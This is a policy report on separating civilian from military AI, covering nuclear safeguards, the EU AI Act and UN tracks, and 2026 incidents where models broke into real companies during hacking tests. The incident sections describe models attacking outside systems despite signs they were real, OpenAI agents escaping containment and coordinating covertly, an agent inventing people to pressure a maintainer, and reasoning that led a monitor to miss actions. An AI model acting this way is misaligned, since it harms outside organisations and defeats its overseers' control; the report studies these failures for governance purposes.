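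The plutonium estimates also show no surge. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), reports that India still makes plutonium for weapons. India's weapons-grade stock was about 500 kg in 2006, and IPFM's profile of India puts it at about 700 kg, give or take 160. An extra 60 to 100 kg a year since 2014 would have raised the stock well above a tonne.

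This is weaker evidence than it looks, because IPFM attributes the whole stock to CIRUS and Dhruva. If India had secretly made weapons-grade plutonium at Kaiga, the estimate could miss it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) believed a smaller share of the plutonium in India's weapons came from power reactors. Outsiders also can't tell how many bombs India would have built without imported uranium.

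The larger source may be the new breeder at Kalpakkam. It burns reactor-grade plutonium in its core and produces weapons-grade plutonium in the uranium around the core. Mian and colleagues expected it to produce about 130 kg a year, starting around 2010, but India announced only in March 2024 that it had begun loading the fuel. South Asian Voices (2026) puts the potential at 140 kg a year, enough for 35 warheads, and describes Pakistan's worry about it. Anil Kakodkar, who headed India's Department of Atomic Energy, had said openly that the breeder must stay off the civilian list partly to maintain the nuclear deterrent. Mian and colleagues acknowledge that the deal didn't create this problem, because inspectors would have had no access to the breeder without the deal either.

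### The same reactors on both sides of the line

The division did not by itself make accidents less likely in either group of reactors. Inspectors have access to the 220 MW reactors at Kakrapar but not to those at Kaiga, although both sets of reactors have the same basic design.

In December 2004 a tsunami flooded the seawater pumps at the Madras power station, and the operators shut down the reactor that was running. India's separation plan of March 2006 left the station outside international safeguards. Listing it as civilian would have let inspectors count its fuel but would not have protected the pumps from flooding.

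Foreign trade may have made India's civilian reactors safer, if suppliers provided better equipment or advice. The reactors that India classed as military would have benefited less, because the deal opened trade only for civilian facilities.

### An inference for data centres

No country has yet divided its data centres this way, so this example is an inference from the Indian case. Suppose a government runs both commercial and military AI on its existing computers. It buys new chips for data centres that it declares civilian, and keeps its promise never to use them for military work. It then moves the commercial work to the new data centres, which frees the old ones for the armed forces. Military computing would grow even though inspectors at the declared sites would find nothing wrong.

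Switching chips from civilian to military use would probably be easier than switching uranium. India would have had to run a power reactor in an unusual way and then extract the plutonium, whereas the same chips can often run a company's model one day and an army's the next. To detect the switch, inspectors would need to know the country's total computing capacity, including undeclared capacity.

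## European and UN rules that leave out military AI

India decided for itself which of its reactors were military. European governments have similar freedom over the AI they use for defence and national security, because the main European and UN rules on AI don't cover those uses. In other respects, the EU's rules are almost the reverse of nuclear safeguards. Companies must look for dangerous behaviour in civilian AI, but nobody checks whether that AI stays in civilian use.

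### What "exclusively" does in the EU's law

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, sets rules for companies and public bodies that sell or use AI in the EU. Article 2 excludes an AI system from these rules to the extent that it is sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both private and public organisations, so it covers a company that makes targeting software for an army as well as the army itself.

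The word "exclusively" stops a company from exempting a product from the Act by finding one military customer. If the company sells the same translation software to hospitals and to an army, the software isn't exclusively military, and the company has to follow the Act. The words "in so far" keep the army's own use of the software outside the Act.

Recital 24 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that have both military and civilian uses. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties by themselves.

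| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military use | No |
| An army uses a system that a company sells to civilians | Not to the army's use, but the civilian sales remain covered |
| A company sells a system for both military and civilian use | Yes, and the company must comply, but an army may still use the system outside the rules |
| A police force or aid agency uses a military system, even temporarily | Yes, and the police force or aid agency must make sure the system complies |

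In the last case, the duty falls on the new user, not the manufacturer. An aid agency that borrows an army's software to plan a rescue becomes responsible for software it didn't build, and the army may refuse to share the technical documents.

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a summary for the public, describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. This is misleading, because the exemption in Article 2 of the AI Act depends on how a system is sold and used. The Act applies to software designed for soldiers once the police start using it, and does not apply to an army's use of software designed for accountants.

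The Act does cover ordinary policing, so governments also need to separate national security from law enforcement. For example, the Act bans the police from using live facial recognition to find a suspect in a crowd, except in a few situations and under strict conditions. An intelligence service looking for the same person on national security grounds does not have to meet those conditions.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice and that the Act's exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that telephone and internet companies must follow EU privacy law even when a government orders them to give data to its security services. The AI Act's exclusion seems broader, because it covers private companies that do national security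 work. A future ruling could narrow it. For now, governments can largely decide for themselves what counts as national security, and the Act doesn't set up a register of the systems they exclude.

### Can a general-purpose model benefit?

The military exclusion in Article 2 refers only to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models. A model becomes part of a system when a developer adds other components, such as a chat window. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army therefore can't use the exclusion to avoid its duties for the model. It also wouldn't qualify because it isn't selling the model exclusively for military use.

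Read literally, the exclusion wouldn't cover a model built only for a defence ministry either, but a court would probably still find that such a model falls outside the Act. Article 2 also protects each country's powers over national security, whoever does the work. And the duties on general-purpose models apply to organisations that place a model on the EU market, which a ministry that trains a model for its own use probably hasn't done.

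The exclusion therefore does little to help companies that sell widely used models. It matters more after the sale, because the Act can require a company to test a model before release but can't require an army to supervise what the model does.

### Duties on the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires every company that provides a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training data and, unless the model is open-source, to keep technical documents about it. Article 55 sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which is risk that comes specifically from the most capable models and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

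Under *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), providers of these models have four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from developing, selling or using it.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them.
- They must protect the model and its hardware against attack.

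Most of these duties concern safety, and the last is mainly about security. None of them resembles safeguards, because nobody has to account for where copies of the model go.

The Act uses training compute to determine which models these duties cover. It presumes that a model has the most advanced capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A modern AI chip might perform about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in about a month.

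This rule is hazard-based, because the amount of computing is the same whether the model will write advertisements or diagnose cancer. However, passing the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a company can contest, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission can also change the criteria as the technology develops. Some of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release, according to the recital reproduced with the EU AI Act's *Chapter V*, and better algorithms make any fixed threshold less reliable, as Daley concedes.

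The examples of systemic risk in recital 110 of the EU's AI Act include major accidents, unintended problems in controlling a model, models that copy themselves, and deliberate misuse, such as help with making weapons. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. European law therefore deals directly with the danger that a civilian model acts against its operators' wishes, which civil-military separation doesn't address.

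Many smaller accidents aren't systemic, so the duties on advanced models may be little help if a chatbot gives one patient false medical advice. The Act has other rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI in some medical devices, but the EU has postponed them.

### What is in force in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the military exclusion and the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, but delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and national authorities weren't ready.

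| Rule | Start date | In force now? |
|---|---|---|
| The original bans, including certain kinds of social scoring | February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Yes, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Yes |
| Telling people about AI-generated content | August 2026, with a delay until December for marking by existing systems | Yes |
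| Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2026 | Yes |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | December 2027 | No |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 | No |

Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the Omnibus left the August 2026 start of enforcement unchanged. The delay affects ordinary civilian accidents more than the military exclusion does, because the postponed requirements cover problems such as unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy in systems that decide who gets a job or help doctors treat patients. Other laws, including those on medical devices, apply in the meantime. But many high-risk systems already on sale when the new requirements start will be exempt until their makers significantly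 change the design.

The European Commission can now demand information about the most advanced AI models, test them and require their providers to reduce risks, according to its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have it withdraw a model from the market. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions aren't enough.

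The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When inspecting a company in these cases, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Unlike nuclear inspectors' seals, these are meant to preserve evidence that a company broke the rules.

The European Commission can insist on testing an AI model, whereas the IAEA needs an invitation to review a reactor's safety. The Commission can do this because EU members have already given it powers over their common market and because American companies want to sell there, two advantages a UN agency would lack.

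It is less certain whether the AI Office has enough staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had not signed. Meta must still follow the law, but has to show its compliance in another way.

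### The Council of Europe's looser exclusion

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States have signed the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. It is meant to protect those three values, so it deals with accidents only indirectly.

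The Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence altogether, as the Council's founding statute of 1949 does. A country also doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's democratic institutions.

The AI Act's exclusion has no such condition, which makes the convention look stricter in this respect, although the condition mostly repeats obligations that a country already has. The convention's exclusion is broader in one way, because it has no equivalent of the Act's "exclusively". A government could argue that its work on a system with both security and civilian uses is exempt because it is related to national security.

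The convention also lets each country choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or address the risks from those companies in another way. It gives no regulator the power to demand access to a model, and it sets no compute threshold. Even without the exclusion for defence, the convention would do much less than the AI Act to make a company test a civilian model for loss of control.

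### The UN's separate tracks

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus, in resolution 79/325, to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, and neither can set rules. The panel, which the United Nations' *FAQ* describes as the first global scientific body on AI, has 40 members who review the evidence. The Dialogue is a forum where governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's findings and other subjects.

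Governments discuss military AI in separate meetings. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024, and a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. In June 2026 governments also held informal exchanges there on military AI more generally. These were only discussions, so they could not impose limits on armed forces.

The Dialogue's first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, could not bind governments either. Under the resolution, it produces a co-chairs' summary, not a negotiated agreement. Any attempt to agree on common priorities is left to consultations connected with the second session, due in New York in 2027. A government that wanted common rules for one model used by both hospitals and armies would therefore have to attend two sets of UN meetings, neither of which could adopt such rules.

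The United Nations panel completed its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in time for the July session. The report covers accidents and loss of control even though the panel has no military mandate. It concludes that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. According to the panel, ensuring that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) behave as intended is an unsolved problem.

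In section 4.2 of the report, the panel explains that it leaves out autonomous weapons and other military applications because the resolution says the panel's activities "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". For the same reason, it treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside its mandate to the extent that the military domain is involved. It lists chemical and biological misuse by "non-State actors" as a subject on which the evidence is still poor. The panel can therefore examine whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so.

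This division is awkward because much of the evidence would be the same on both sides of it. A test of whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions doesn't depend on who wants them. An army would have better equipment and more trained staff than most terrorists, so the model might help it less, but the panel may not compare the two.

### Dangerous cyber capabilities

The panel's discussion of cyber attacks shows that a civilian mandate can still cover a lot. Much of the discussion concerns Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding faults in software. In early testing, advanced models found many unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash a computer by sending it two malformed packets. Another was a 16-year-old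 flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tools had run that part of the code five million times without detecting the flaw.

A model also used publicly known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to work out how an ordinary user could take full control of a machine. Developers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. With help from advanced models, they fixed 423 in April 2026. The panel also cites CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities across 1,507 tasks. The best preview models of 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, compared with 22.6% for systems a year earlier.

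The United Nations panel describes this as a dual-use problem, because the same skill helps defenders repair flaws and attackers exploit them. It notes that developers limited access to their most capable models and that international governance has gaps. It doesn't discuss what an army's hackers might do with such a model.

For a software company deciding what to repair, that omission hardly matters, because the flaw in OpenBSD is the same whether a criminal or a soldier exploits it. The omission matters more for questions about behaviour, such as whether armed forces will keep flaws secret to use them, or how an AI-run attack might spread from a military target to a hospital. Civilians would suffer the effects, but the panel can't study the military decisions that cause them.

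### The case for leaving military AI out

The EU AI Act leaves out military AI mainly because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member country, which recital 24 of the Act relies on. If the Act had tried to regulate intelligence services, it would have been vulnerable in court, and governments might not have agreed to it. The legal argument is weaker for private companies, given the Court of Justice's 2020 ruling, and weaker still for defence, where the EU has some policies of its own.

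There is also a practical case for the exclusion, since governments that disagree about weapons may still agree on how to test a chatbot. The UN resolution passed by consensus. The panel's members, who come from countries including the United States, China and Russia and serve in a personal capacity, reached broad agreement on a report that discusses loss of control. They probably wouldn't have agreed as quickly if they had also needed to assess their countries' military programmes. The exclusion didn't remove all opposition, though. A month after the resolution passed, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

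Recital 24 gives another justification, that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in warfare. This is convincing for weapons, because a law meant to protect people's health and safety can't sensibly be used to certify a missile, and the laws of war already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. But these laws were made mainly for armed conflict. They give little guidance on testing AI that schedules aircraft maintenance in peacetime, even though a mistake could bring down a plane over a town. Many countries must also review new weapons for legality, but office software isn't a weapon, and governments rarely publish the reviews.

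### What the exclusions cost

The rules still leave a gap for AI with both civilian and military uses, as Boulanin and colleagues found in the Global Digital Compact. The AI Act closes part of this gap by covering models and systems that companies sell to both civilian and military customers. It does not cover the military's own use, even for purposes unrelated to fighting.

The loss of information may be more serious. If an army uses a commercial model to manage its supplies, and the model ignores an instruction and deletes the records, a hospital that uses the same model could have the same problem. The company has to report serious incidents with its most advanced models, but it can't report one it doesn't know about, and the Act doesn't require the army to tell the company. The operators of Chernobyl similarly lacked information about the earlier accident at Leningrad.

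Governments could share information about accidents without applying all of the AI Act to their armed forces. The 1986 treaty on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents is a precedent, since it covers military reactors too. An equivalent for AI might require armed forces to report faults in commercial models to the developer, with the details of the military operation removed. Some armed forces would refuse, because a report of how a model fails could help an enemy trigger the failure. But they would also have a reason to cooperate, since they depend on the developer to repair the fault.

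The exclusion has these drawbacks, but it doesn't determine how safe civilian AI is. The Act protects civilians through the duties it places on developers. The developer of a hospital's chatbot would have to run the same tests if the EU deleted the exclusion. Deleting Article 55, however, would end the EU requirement that developers of advanced models test them for loss of control, even if the exclusion stayed. The exclusion may still have helped civilians indirectly by making the Act acceptable to governments.

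## Civilian AI models that broke into real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers while being tested for dangerous behaviour. European law requires developers of the most capable models to run such tests. These were commercial models or research versions, and no published account mentions an army or a military customer. The intrusions are therefore the most direct evidence so far that civilian AI can do harm without military involvement.

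### What Anthropic's models were supposed to do

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents that happened during "capture the flag" tests. In these tests, the tester invents a scenario and hides secret information, the flag, on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It runs the tests without the filters that block hacking in its public products, so that it can measure the most the model can do.

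Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. But Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment, had left it connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise and continued |
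| **Claude Mythos 5** | It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | It kept concluding that the internet was simulated |
| **An internal research model** | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

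According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company started checking its records in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's search missed some records, so it did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

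### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up, arguing that models told they had no internet access could reasonably take real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on with the task, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning".

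Mythos 5 was the worst case. It needed an email address to open the account required to publish its package. It tried to raise money for a phone number so it could register an address, failed, and eventually found a free email provider. Early in the run, it had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

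Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

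In these reruns, the internal research model usually continued the attack, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it lacked permission.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These figures probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models correctly believed the situation was fake.

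Anthropic thinks one of its own training decisions contributed. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic chose the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. The company now considers this a mistake. The choice was an ordinary commercial decision, and a rule about military use would not have affected it.

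### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company let its test environments download software through an internal service. AI agents working on separate tasks found they could use this service to leave one another messages, and later to reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

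The agents were trying to pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Many agents already had the right answer but believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. The software did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

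METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in an independent review that about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

An OpenAI team had noticed some of the messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related breakdown in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents soon rebuilt their message board.

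### The Meta, Google and British cases

Irregular's test environment also mistakenly gave a Meta model, Muse Spark, internet access. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that the model exploited a security flaw at another company and, according to the news site The Information, changed that company's internal system.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during another test run by Irregular. As at Anthropic, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real, and reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

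Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them. It may have known for only about seven weeks by then, since Irregular told Sabin that it notified the companies in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) nonetheless accuses Google in its headline of keeping quiet for months.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access for a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test across seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged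 that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

### What a check against diversion would have found

| Who ran or commissioned the test | How the models reached the internet | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Irregular's misconfigured environment | Anthropic searched its old records |
| **OpenAI** | The models got past its controls | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and an alert at OpenAI led to the cause |
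| **Meta** | Irregular's misconfigured environment | Irregular told Meta |
| **Google** | Irregular's misconfigured environment | Irregular told Google, and a newspaper told the public |
| **AISI** | AISI allowed it | AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic |

None of these accounts describes a military actor, purpose or transfer. AISI is a government body, but it belongs to the science ministry.

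The companies hadn't moved any models or chips to military use, so an inspector looking for diversion would have correctly found nothing wrong. That finding would not have helped Hugging Face, much as the IAEA's correct findings about Japan did not protect Fukushima.

Someone could have caught Irregular's error by checking that the supposedly isolated machines really were isolated. This safety check would be just as useful at a military laboratory.

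### Three causes

OpenAI (2026) attributed the incidents its outside testers had found to a combination of test configurations and the models' growing abilities. The models' conduct is a third cause, and each cause needs a different remedy.

The human errors were the easiest to prevent. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Ross McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, similarly argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the main lesson of both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases is about containment. This argument is convincing for the tests at Irregular, but less so for OpenAI, whose models defeated the containment, and for the British AISI's tests. Mistakes in some of AISI's instructions made the tasks seem impossible within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had the information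 they needed.

The models' behaviour mattered too, since a model with an open connection doesn't have to attack anyone. Gemini stopped when it recognised a real company, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on, but their tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Anthropic's simulations of ordinary software work provide better evidence. Mythos 5 tried to break out of its isolated environment in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, so developers can apparently reduce this behaviour a lot.

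Capability determines how much damage an error can do. Anthropic's models mostly needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, while OpenAI's models found and combined previously unknown flaws. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reports that in May a version of Mythos became the first model to complete the harder of AISI's two simulated network attacks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its next model, Astra, over cyber concerns.

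Anthropic's public products have protections that these tests lacked. Its hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But one of its monitors, which reviews records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify them as not real. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when the reasoning was included and about half when it was removed.

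In September, OpenAI called for mandatory "capability-based" safety rules in the United States, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). These rules would be hazard-based. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws wouldn't cover these incidents.

### Criminals and other private users

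Nobody at these companies wanted the models to attack outsiders. Deliberate misuse is a separate danger, which Boulanin and colleagues studied in 2025 work for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They consulted more than 200 experts over about three years and asked a much smaller group, drawn from government, universities, civil society and industry, to rate from 0 to 5 their concern about three kinds of misuse.

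| Kind of misuse | Experts who gave the top rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Political, such as deception or surveillance | 14 of 15 | 4.9 |
| Cyber attacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 |

These ratings show what a small, invited group worried about, and they don't measure how likely each harm is. Boulanin and colleagues also noticed that AI researchers tended to emphasise what was new about a threat, while specialists in the area under threat compared it with older technologies. The experts agreed that misuse would happen but disagreed about how severe it would be.

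They were more divided about accidents, including the possibility that AI might escape human control, which the study classed as speculative. The agents behind the 2026 intrusions are far less capable than the superintelligent systems in that scenario, but agents have now been documented evading the limits that people set for them. The study also observed that most civilian failures have no immediate effect on international security. This still holds, since none of the intrusions is known to have caused a dispute between countries.

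Criminals have already used civilian models. Boulanin and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which criminals used Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransoms and write threats. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group's findings included the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals planned to use the attack widely, but their own mistakes probably hindered them, and the software's maker has since fixed the flaw.

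By September, Google still had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nobody directing them, unlike the criminal attacks that Google knew about.

### A trial with 153 novices

The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked individually on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

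The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models ran without their usual safety filters, so the filters can't explain the result. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The result is consistent with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit.

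The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 didn't turn beginners into competent virologists. It provides little evidence about skilled scientists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Axios reported in August that Stanford researchers had used AI to create a synthetic virus. This doesn't contradict the trial, because the researchers were experts with a proper laboratory. For now, the evidence that civilian AI is dangerous without military involvement is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

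### Is hacking a military capability?

A defender of separation could argue that the tests measured a military skill, since armies and intelligence agencies break into computers. On this view, the intrusions were weapons accidents, more like the fire at Windscale, a British reactor that made plutonium for bombs, than the meltdowns at Fukushima, a civilian power plant.

This argument depends on what "dual-use" means. Boulanin and colleagues point out that some people use the term more broadly, for anything that can be used for both good and harm, whether or not the harm is military. Hacking is dual-use in that sense too, since a criminal with no military ties can use it to steal a hospital's records.

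Civilian demand for the skill is also large. Anthropic considered Mythos too good at hacking for general release and gave it to a group of trusted organisations, which according to Fortune (2026) included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Such companies want to find the flaws in their software before attackers do. If regulators classed that ability as military, they would probably have to class the best commercial programming models as military too. Most frontier models would then count as military, even though most of their users are civilians.

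In every one of these tests, people had told the models to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The intrusions are therefore weaker evidence of how a model would behave when answering patients' questions for a clinic. Anthropic's tests on ordinary software work suggest that models can be reckless outside hacking too, but those tests were simulations designed to provoke recklessness.

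### Would the worst harm still come through states?

States have more money, skilled staff and patience than most criminals. After Google reported the criminal case in May, John Hultquist, chief analyst of its threat intelligence group, wrote that well-resourced states were probably doing the same, according to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. The article also describes an earlier case, in which Anthropic accused state-backed Chinese hackers of using Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. States also have an advantage in biological weapons, because past programmes were expensive and difficult.

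The objection may well be right about the largest deliberate attacks. It is less clearly right about accidents, because an agent can act without permission even when no government is behind it. The 2026 cases offer mixed evidence on how far such agents could go. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, but OpenAI found that some of its agents had stopped working on their own tasks and started gathering access and credentials for the group, which some of them called a "swarm".

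Civilian AI accidents need their own rules even if states remain the greater danger. Governments regulate reactor safety, although a nuclear war would kill far more people than the Chernobyl accident did.

A check against diversion might not catch the states either. The hackers whom Anthropic accused were using a commercial model, so they didn't need to remove anything from a declared civilian site. An inspector at Anthropic's data centres would have seen a civilian company running a civilian model for what looked like another customer.

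## One AI model for civilian and military customers

The American armed forces have used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic also sells Claude to businesses and the public. In early 2026, the company and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had a dispute over two possible military uses of the model. The dispute led to two lawsuits, and the court papers describe in unusual detail how the civilian and military versions of one model differ.

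### The two disputed uses

Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were good at first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Military users had looser terms than the public, and by January 2026 they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But Anthropic had always prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

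In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include such a term.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Better technology might one day resolve this safety concern. His main argument about surveillance was that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. A more reliable model would make that problem worse, although he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

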